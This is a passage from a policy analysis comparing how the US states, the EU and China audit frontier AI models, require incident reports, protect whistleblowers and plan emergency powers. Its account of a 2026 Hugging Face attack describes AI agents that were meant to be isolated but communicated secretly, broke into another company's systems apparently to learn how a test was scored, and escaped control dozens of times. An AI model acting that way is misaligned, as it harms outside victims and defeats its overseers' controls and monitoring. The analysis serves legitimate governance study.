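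The audit also comes late for a model released in 2027. The duties to publish a framework and to audit it begin on the same day, and by then the trillion-parameter model would have been public for four months. If the auditor examines a full year of compliance, the first report could appear when the model is well over a year old.

The audit required by Illinois SB 315 independently checks a company's claims about itself, but it doesn't require anyone to test the model. Supporters present the law as an end to blind trust. Illinois Senate Democrats quote its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, as saying that "the public has had to simply trust" developers about their testing. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

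This may help explain why the audit requirement met so little resistance. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously and OpenAI endorsed it. On the day of the vote, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the laws of all three states.

### How California and New York dropped their audits

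California legislators had approved audits twice before. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required an annual third-party audit from January 2026. According to the Legislature's summary, the Attorney General could have seen the unredacted report on request.

SB 53 did not require audits when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. The committee added an annual third-party audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would start in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill no longer included the audit requirement. The committee's later analysis, published by the California Legislature, lists the omission first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying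 by the technology industry.

A less noticed deletion may have harmed the public more in the short run. The July text would have required developers to disclose how long outside testers had access before launch, whether the testers were independent, and what limits the company put on their work or on what they could say about it. The final law requires large developers to disclose only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". That phrase could cover anything from two months of work by a team that is free to publish to two days with a model that refuses most questions, under a contract that forbids the testers to discuss the results.

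An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit, but its sponsors removed the requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Illinois's audit requirement came a year later and starts two years before the date California's committee had chosen. Auditors in Illinois will have 18 months from the governor's signature to prepare.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

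The two California laws that Newsom signed in 2026 regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted in July that several bills had proposed requiring independent AI audits, but that California had enacted none of these requirements.

AB 1405 sets up the register of auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes the 2025 version, which requires auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency and pay a fee before conducting a "covered audit", from January 2027. They must follow generally accepted industry best practices and give the audited company a written report. An early draft at the California Legislature also required auditors to file their operating procedures in enough detail for a third party to judge whether they audit properly. Filing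 these procedures would help even if audits were not mandatory, because rival auditors and academics could criticise a weak method before companies relied on it.

The 2025 version covers only audits that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform. SB 53 requires no such audit, so a developer that voluntarily had its safety framework audited could use an unregistered auditor.

As amended in June 2026, SB 813 created a seven-member commission, due by July 2027, to write the standards and review them every year. The commission also develops rules for suspending auditors who misstate results or have conflicts of interest. Its members are two people from AI businesses of different sizes, an academic expert on AI safety, representatives of civil society and of workers, the president of the state's accountancy board, and the Attorney General. The board president and the Attorney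 General can each send someone else.

An auditor that can judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum may become an "independent verification organisation". In effect, the state certifies the better auditors, and companies can seek their approval as a mark of quality. A company is not liable merely because it falls short of a commission standard. Trade associations still opposed the bill, perhaps because voluntary standards can later become compulsory, as has happened in practice in China.

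### Who hires the verifier?

California's November report proposes making the verifiers' work compulsory. According to UA.News, the verifiers would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. California would go further than Illinois, where the auditor checks the company's conduct and the state may see only a redacted report.

Who hires the tester matters more when testing is mandatory. A verifier whose client can replace it next year has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies, for example, gave high grades to bad mortgage securities before 2008. The problem already exists in AI. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". METR's own work depends on access to the labs, which gives the admission some weight.

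The report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations itself and be able to revoke the licence of a verifier that lacks independence or expertise. Assignment is the stronger remedy because a developer annoyed with a verifier can't hire a different one next time. Assignment works less well with only three or four qualified verifiers, since the state would hesitate to revoke the licence of one it can't replace.

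Another recommendation would add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay verifiers, to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster. Academics could use the cluster for safety research, but the surcharge would add more to the cost of a thorough check than to that of a superficial one. If developers choose how much checking to buy, they will buy less. A flat charge on large developers would raise the same money without that effect.

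Frequent testing also carries a risk that ordinary product tests rarely do, because testing whether an agent can break into computers gives it a reason to do so. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test. A licence for verifiers should therefore cover the security of the test site as well as the testers' skill.

Some developers accept compulsory testing in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that qualified third parties should have to test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. In 2024 Anthropic was more tentative and wanted to prototype a testing regime first.

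### The European Commission as inspector

The European Union gives its inspector the strongest legal powers. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use them against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. For the trillion-parameter model, it might ask for the raw results behind the 18% figure, the number of participants and the instructions they received. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

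A provider that sends false or incomplete information, or refuses access, risks a fine even if its model turns out to be safe. The threat of a fine gives the AI Office a great advantage over an outside auditor. If a client hides a document, the auditor can only withdraw or complain in the report.

The Code of Practice adds outside tests that apply whether or not an official suspects a problem. Before launch, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, alongside its own tests. It is exempt if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed the full process, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the AI Office should watch how often companies use it, because a company that offers low fees or insists on a harsh secrecy clause can easily fail to find anyone.

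Four months is too short to show how willing the Commission is to use these powers. In the preceding year it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith. Using the powers well also requires officials who know what to look for in source code and 10,000 pages of test logs, and the companies that produced the logs can pay such people much more.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

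The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with five developers. The first agreement, from August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release. The centre's tests are valuable because it can use classified knowledge that no private biologist has. But it can neither compel a company to take part nor stop a release, and, like METR, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

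The executive order of June 2026 also relies on consent. In *United States*, the lawyer Tam describes the resulting framework as one for government cybersecurity evaluations. A model that passes one may still be dangerous in other ways. For example, it could be poor at finding software vulnerabilities but very good at correcting an amateur's mistakes with a biological virus. Because the government keeps its criteria secret, outsiders can't judge how much a pass shows even about cybersecurity risk.

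The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to the Illinois audit. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but if a signatory promises an outside auditor in its California safety framework, SB 53 obliges it to keep that promise. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a company's intentions by checking whether its framework includes the promise.

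Congress could make some audits and testing compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, includes independent audits, and other bipartisan bills would require evaluations before deployment.

### State-backed testing in China

China's regulators inspect AI services under binding rules. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires a provider under inspection to explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and to give inspectors technical help. A public chatbot must also pass a test by local offices of the cyberspace regulator before it can launch. Officials question the chatbot themselves, mostly about forbidden content, and a company that fails has to change its model and try again.

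State-backed institutes test for more severe risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and found no model in the red zone. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current danger, but it does show that Chinese institutions can run such tests. Regulators could add them to the filing procedure without a new statute. A state laboratory is independent of the companies but not of the government, which wants Chinese AI to succeed. Foreign experts would therefore want to repeat the tests before relying on a favourable result.

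### Evidence from SB 53's first year

Nobody has published a systematic count of which developers complied with SB 53 in 2026. The closest thing to an official review is the November Carnegie study, whose stated aim is to guide the law's implementation. Ziosi concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Companies have begun making disclosures while the means of checking them are still being developed.

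The study's list of contributors also shows how few specialists there are. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the state office that receives reports under SB 53, and an adviser now works at OpenAI. The study discloses these moves, and all three finished their work on it before they moved. But if a company, a regulator and an auditor recruit from the same few dozen people, strict conflict-of-interest rules will exclude many of the best candidates.

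The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which examined what the companies published, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had issued or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. These gaps fit the incentive that SB 53 gives companies to promise little. The index credited Anthropic for promising third-party audits, although the institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and might be expected to judge companies severely.

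Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) used a four-level scale to compare the text of SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI, including safety, accountability and data stewardship. It found only partial or vague agreement and concluded that the law delivers "disclosure of intent". The analysis is sometimes relevant to this debate, but it is not evidence on compliance, since it examined the law's text and appeared in January 2026, before companies had had time to comply with much.

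The best-documented dispute about a release concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026 that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and alleged that the company had released this one without them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had complied with the law. According to Fortune, state officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

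The Midas Project noticed the problem by comparing two public documents, so disclosure helped. But ten months later, outsiders still can't tell who was right, because that depends partly on OpenAI's internal records.

Bonta's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is even for the state to get such records. He opened the investigation and served a subpoena in September 2026. In November he sued OpenAI and accused it of obstruction. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the claim that OpenAI stonewalled the state's inquiries. The complaint says the company sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. His office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and has not answered detailed questions about those incidents,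 according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesman said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations. The dispute is partly about what information a company must hand over, which SB 53 doesn't specify. The Attorney General had to rely on his general powers and base his claims on public nuisance and unfair competition. In Europe, the AI Office could have demanded the same information under the AI Act and treated an incomplete answer as a violation in itself.

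### Subjective judgments and missing verification

Industry opponents of mandatory audits object that auditors must make subjective judgments. The company in the earlier example skipped 10 of 200 safety reviews. One auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might not, especially if one of the ten involved the most capable model. A company could suffer a damaging public report, and perhaps an investigation, because it happened to hire the stricter auditor.

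Financial auditors routinely make such judgments, for example when they estimate how much of a bank's lending will never be repaid. Banks are audited anyway, and the profession handles the problem with common standards, written records of the reasoning and penalties for negligence. AI auditing has little of this yet, which is an argument for building it quickly. Much of the work is also factual. In the Codex dispute, people could reasonably disagree about what the framework required, but an auditor could have established whether the safeguards existed on the day of release and reported the ambiguity separately.

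The objection applies more strongly to some of the standards planned under SB 813. The June 2026 version required a verification organisation to be able to judge whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, users and possible harm. Two competent verifiers could disagree completely about that. Such a standard is tolerable for a voluntary mark of quality, but a legal condition for releasing a model would need a measurable limit.

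Perhaps a better objection is that audits change what companies promise. A developer that expects an auditor may replace "we will investigate any sign of deception" with "we will run our deception test once before release", because the second promise is easier to prove. The company would then pass more audits while doing less safety work. Minimum standards reduce this danger, since a company can't remove a test that the state requires.

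Critics on the other side think SB 53 requires too little verification. ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in 2026 support this objection. A watchdog found the Codex problem, and the state began to investigate OpenAI's testing only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

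Brookings is more favourable, arguing that annual framework updates, quarterly summaries to regulators and compulsory incident reports create a continuous feedback loop. Regular reports do make it harder for a company to keep a false account consistent, and false statements are illegal. But the company writes all these documents, so if it misjudges its own safeguards in good faith, it will repeat the mistake in each summary without breaking any rule. The reports on internal use are also confidential, so outside groups such as the Midas Project can't check them against other evidence.

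ARI's objection is the stronger one, but California can act on it before the auditing industry matures. The legislature could restore the disclosure requirements it deleted in 2025 about testers' access, independence and freedom to speak. These would add perhaps a page of text per model, and readers could use them to tell a serious outside test from a brief one.

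## Risk warnings and incident reports

An annual audit is too slow for a danger that develops within days. Officials can learn of such a danger through a warning, given before any harm when somebody has reason to think a model is dangerous, or through an incident report, filed after an event. For example, a developer might warn the state in June that its model can evade the company's monitoring. If the model does so in August and shuts down a hospital's computers, the developer must then file an incident report.

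Risk warnings are more useful than incident reports because there is still time to prevent the harm, but they are harder to regulate. Lawmakers can set a reporting deadline much more easily for an event than for a suspicion, which may grow over months and turn out to be wrong.

### Qualified alerts in the EU

The EU gives independent scientists a formal way to warn the regulator. The European Commission says it has recruited 60 experts for the AI Act's scientific panel. The Commission's text of *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. Neither ground requires that anyone has been harmed, and the panel can issue an alert about a model below the compute threshold.

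In a qualified alert, the panel must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. It can include information it gathered on its own initiative. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, so with 60 members an alert needs 31 votes. The Commission then informs the board of member states' representatives. It may also demand documents or test the model, but is not required to.

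"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which suits a warning. But independent scientists know least about models that a company uses only internally, and collecting 31 votes takes time. An alert therefore works better for a danger that builds over several months, such as steadily rising scores on tests of biological skills, than for an attack in progress. The panel could not have issued an alert when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The provision began to apply three weeks later, on 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*.

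### Summaries of risks from internal use

California, New York and Illinois rely on developers to warn them through regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are usually due every three months, so a company that sends one on 1 July and finishes an alarming assessment on 2 July can wait until 1 October to tell the state, unless the finding also counts as an incident. Developers can set a longer schedule on their own in California, but they need the state agency's agreement in New York and Illinois.

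The California, New York and Illinois statutes do not require an official to review the summary when it arrives. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries.

The rules on sharing are also weaker for warnings than for reports. California's law expressly lets officials pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but this permission does not mention the summaries, and neither does Illinois's. New York's does, and its office can send a summary to any other government body at its discretion. The omission in the other two states could matter a great deal if a summary described a biological danger, because the federal testing centre has access to classified knowledge that a state disaster agency lacks. California officials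 might find another legal basis for sharing a summary, but they would have to reconcile it with their duty to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

### Whistleblowers

A company's summary contains only what the company decided to assess and admit. An employee who thinks the summary is wrong may be the only other person who can warn the state.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company can't forbid such disclosures by contract or punish the employee for them. A large developer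 must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses.

The rules of proof favour the employee. A dismissed employee must show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and award the employee's legal fees.

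The definition of a covered employee is narrow. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster and notices agents communicating where they shouldn't is probably not covered, because assessing that risk is not part of the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer who reports a violation of law, but a model can be dangerous without any violation, particularly when the AI safety law mostly requires companies to follow their own frameworks. Contractors are not clearly covered either, although companies often use outside testers.

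Illinois copied most of these rules from California and added its emergency agency to the list of recipients, but it left out the rules of proof. The Illinois act also sets no civil penalty for retaliation and creates no private right to sue, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, however, protects workers in any job who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That may protect the cluster engineer better than California's special rule does.

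Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks, and to inform staff of their whistleblower policy every year. The promise not to retaliate is broader than the directive because a systemic risk need not involve a breach.

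China's Interim Measures let users complain to regulators about a generative AI service, but do not protect developers' employees. Public complaints are a good way to find forbidden content, but they will rarely reveal a dangerous capability in a model that the public can't use.

### Early warning in China

China has a system for state warnings to the public, which the American laws and the EU's chapter on general-purpose models largely lack. The binding Cybersecurity Law has a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The national cyberspace regulator coordinates how information about threats is collected and analyzed. When the risk of an incident rises, authorities at provincial level and above can ask other departments for information, have experts assess the likely damage, and publish a warning with advice on how to limit it. Amendments that took effect in January 2026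 added an article on AI that calls for stronger risk monitoring and assessment.

The system was built for threats to computer networks. It would work fairly well for a warning that AI agents were attacking a widely used program, because the authorities could tell operators what to fix. It fits less well if a developer discovers that its model can guide an amateur through making a biological virus, because no network is under attack and a detailed public warning might help someone make the virus.

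The AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document, comes closer to addressing that problem by recommending that organisations share information about AI vulnerabilities, threats and incidents and prepare to respond to them. The scholars' draft of March 2024 also provides for AI-specific risk monitoring and early warning. If the eventual law did the same, developers as well as network operators might have to supply the information. At present the government can issue a warning quickly, but only once it has learned about the model.

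### Deadlines, recipients and publication

| Instrument | Event that triggers a report | Deadline and start of the clock | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (binding) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovering it | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals, yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised totals, yearly from 1 January 2028 |
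| Illinois SB 315 (binding from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Anonymised totals, by 1 January 2029 and yearly after that |
| All three states, imminent danger | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovering the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Nothing further specified |
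| EU AI Act (binding) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatic |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively, from learning of the model's involvement | As under the Act | Nothing automatic |
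| China, network incident measures (binding) | Network incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace office, or the infrastructure's supervisor and the police | Nothing automatic |

New York's shorter deadline was a late concession to legislators. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred, but legislators secured a 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

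When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter as much as how long it is. Suppose engineers have good evidence of an incident on 7 October but don't confirm it until 20 October. In New York and Illinois, where the period starts once the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, the report is due on 10 October. In California, the company can argue that it discovered the incident only when it was certain, and that the report is therefore due on 4 November. The reasonable-belief test leads to more false alarms, but a company can amend a mistaken report.

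The American reports can also be very short. They must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. All three states' reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. A company that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. Reports under the Code must cover much more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. The company sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them.

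Outsiders will see little of California's incident reports. CalMatters (2025) notes that nobody can get them through a public records request, and that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly summary as due on 1 January 2027. Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult because there are so few developers. Readers will probably guess the company if the summary describes a single incident in any detail, so officials may leave out the details that would make the summary useful.

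### What counts as an incident

The three state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

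Only the deception item can apply before anyone or anything is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the trillion-parameter model and nobody gets hurt, these definitions don't require the developer to report the theft. The thieves could use the model for years, and the first reportable event might be an attack that kills people.

The definition also leads to odd results for property damage. If an agent escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million of machinery in an empty factory, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, because the loss is below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk and nobody is injured. The developer does have to report the same accident if a night guard breaks a wrist in it.

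The 24-hour rule has the same weakness, because it applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger. If an agent gained control of a water treatment plant and its developer found out before the agent had changed anything, no injury would have occurred. The event would not yet be a critical safety incident, unless the agent had deceived the developer in the way the definition requires. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but an emergency rule should not depend on that. The legislature could fix this by replacing "critical safety incident" in the rule with "loss of control or unauthorised access".

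The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than the law's reporting rules do. It includes theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property, even without injury. This definition only helps determine which employees have special protection, so it does not create a duty to report the theft.

The EU's definition is broader. It covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (AI Act, quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The destroyed factory would easily qualify. But the definition still requires one of these outcomes to occur, and several of its terms are vague. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance, published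 in September, explains them only for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and does not cover the separate duty on providers of systemic-risk models. Latham & Watkins finds that the Code leaves the criteria open too, so a frontier developer must decide for itself how much damage is "serious".

China's network rules set a much lower threshold for financial loss. An incident counts as "relatively major" if it causes direct losses above 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The operator of the affected network must report it within four hours, even if it doesn't know the source of the attack. A developer whose agent damages someone else's network might have nothing to report under these rules. The Interim Measures also require AI providers to tell regulators about illegal content their services produce.

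### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

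According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. No deaths or injuries are known, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. That rules out the first three parts of the American definition.

The deception item is harder to apply. The agents got around a control by communicating when they were supposed to be isolated, but breaking a restriction is not necessarily deception. If they also hid the board or disguised their messages, the argument for reporting is much stronger. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would subvert its own controls. The incident must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic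 risk. Hundreds of agents cooperated in a real attack, which is good evidence of that, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were seeking information about a test and did limited damage. A cautious company would have reported the incident, though a company could have defended a decision not to.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Was the attack reportable? | Deadline, counted from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
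| California SB 53 | Yes | Only under the deception item, which is arguable | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | No | As in California | 23 July |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | As in California | 23 July |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | Unclear | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories such as OpenAI | Probably, as a cyberattack | 25 July |

The European answers hold only if the Act covers the model. If the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never placed on the EU market, the company could argue that it had no duties there. If the Act did apply, the answer would depend on whether the break-in caused serious harm to property or breached data protection law. The Code partly avoids this difficulty because its five-day tier covers serious cybersecurity breaches and explicitly mentions cyberattacks.

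All the deadlines in the table start on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI ran the test and could presumably have checked its own records sooner, but the deadlines don't start until someone at the company notices what happened. Poor monitoring therefore delays the report, and no state deadline corrects this. Requiring companies to review agents' logs within a day or two of a test would speed up reporting more than cutting California's deadline from 15 days to three.

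It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed an incident report with California's Office of Emergency Services, and any such report would be exempt from public records requests. OpenAI published a technical report and notified the affected organisations, but neither is the same as notifying the state. Bonta based his lawsuit on laws other than SB 53, which is consistent with doubts about whether SB 53's reporting duty applied, though his office may have had other reasons.

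### The Medicare portal

The Australian government was late to learn of another AI incident, which involved the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The delay shows a limit of all the reporting rules above. Under these rules, reports go to the developer's regulators, not to the people or governments affected. A Californian company could report an intrusion into an Australian portal to California's government on time, and the Australian government might still not know about it. SB 53 allows officials to forward the report to the US federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

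The company might not even have to report the incident to California, because unauthorised access to a health portal causes no bodily injury in itself, however many patients' records it exposes. The 24-hour rule could in principle lead the company to contact a foreign police force, since it refers to an authority "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", but only if the incident qualified and lives were in imminent danger. The EU's fundamental-rights item refers to obligations under EU law, so it is a poor fit for a breach of Australian records. The Code's tier for cyberattacks is again the closest match.

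Privacy law doesn't fill the gap well. Australia's data breach rules require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but it may not know about the breach. The developer may know but has no duty to notify under these rules because it doesn't hold the data. A simple additional rule would require a developer to tell the owner of any system its model enters without permission, and the owner's government if the system is public. The deadline could be short because the notice would need only a time, a list of affected systems and a contact.

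### Near misses

Under the state definitions, a loss of control that causes no death or bodily injury is reportable only if it also meets the deception item. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted to 80 or more losses of control, most of which therefore probably did not have to be reported. A company also would not have to report a customer who nearly completed a biological weapon with its model before staff noticed and closed the account.

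The EU's rules have a smaller version of the same gap. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, data on near misses belong in a report under the Code only as part of the account of a serious incident. Signatories must watch for near misses, but the regulator may hear about them months later, in a revised model report, or not at all.

Regulators lose a lot of evidence when they receive only injury reports. Suppose each escape from a test environment has a 1% chance of injuring someone. The chance that 80 escapes cause no injuries is 0.99^80, or about 45%. The regulator would then receive no reports and could easily conclude that nothing was wrong, even though each escape gave the company a reason to improve its test environment.

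The main objection to reporting near misses is that companies might look for them less. A developer that must tell the state about every escape has an incentive to run fewer tests or to define an escape narrowly. Regulators could also receive hundreds of trivial reports, such as one about an agent that opened the wrong folder. American aviation offers a partial solution. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. The European Commission has adopted part of this idea. According to act legal, it says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this is weaker than a promise not to punish.

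For frontier AI, a quarterly log might be enough, listing the number of escapes, thefts of weights and serious attempts at misuse, with a paragraph on the worst cases. Real emergencies would still require an immediate call. The log should include tests designed to provoke bad behaviour only when the behaviour got past the test's own barriers, because otherwise developers would have worse records for testing well. New York could perhaps introduce such a log without a new statute, because its office may consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to expand the reporting duty.

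### Warnings between states

An AI agent that escapes in California can reach a server in Shanghai in less than a second, and the Chinese authorities might mistake an attack by it for an American military operation. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel is a political commitment and creates no duty for any company. The next exchange was due by November.

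The two governments had not decided how severe an incident must be before one side tells the other. If they borrowed the American states' catastrophic-risk thresholds, neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare incident would qualify, and neither side would use the channel until a disaster. If they included every unauthorised intrusion, each side would constantly have to decide whether an intrusion was an accident or its own espionage, which it would never report. A workable threshold would cover any unintended attack by an AI agent on the other country's systems, because even an attack that does little damage could be mistaken for a deliberate one.

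A government also can't warn others about an incident until it learns of it. A Californian developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state, which may forward the report to the federal government but has no deadline for doing so. China could therefore receive a warning more than two weeks late even if everyone obeyed the law. The United States would need a faster federal reporting requirement for incidents that cross a border, and China would need a requirement that covers developers as well as network operators.

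The International Health Regulations offer a public health precedent for the threshold. They require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. Officials answer four questions: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify. Under a similar test for AI, the Hugging Face attack would have qualified despite its modest damage, because it was unexpected and likely to cross borders.

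Even with a clear test, governments may not report honestly. The WHO's office in China first learned of the Wuhan pneumonia cases in December 2019 from a statement on the local health commission's website, not from an official notification. An AI channel would have the same problem, and a laboratory's accident might not appear on any public website. Each side will therefore still need its own way to detect attacks, and may use the channel mainly to ask whether an attack it has already noticed was intended.

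## Emergency powers to stop a model

Most frontier models run on computers that their developers control, so in an emergency the developer can usually switch the model off. Emergency powers are for cases when the developer can't do this quickly, doesn't want to, or disagrees with officials about the danger. None of the three American state laws gives officials an express power to stop a model. The European Commission has such a power but would normally need weeks to use it. Chinese regulators can suspend AI services on much wider grounds than catastrophe.

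### The kill switch in SB 1047

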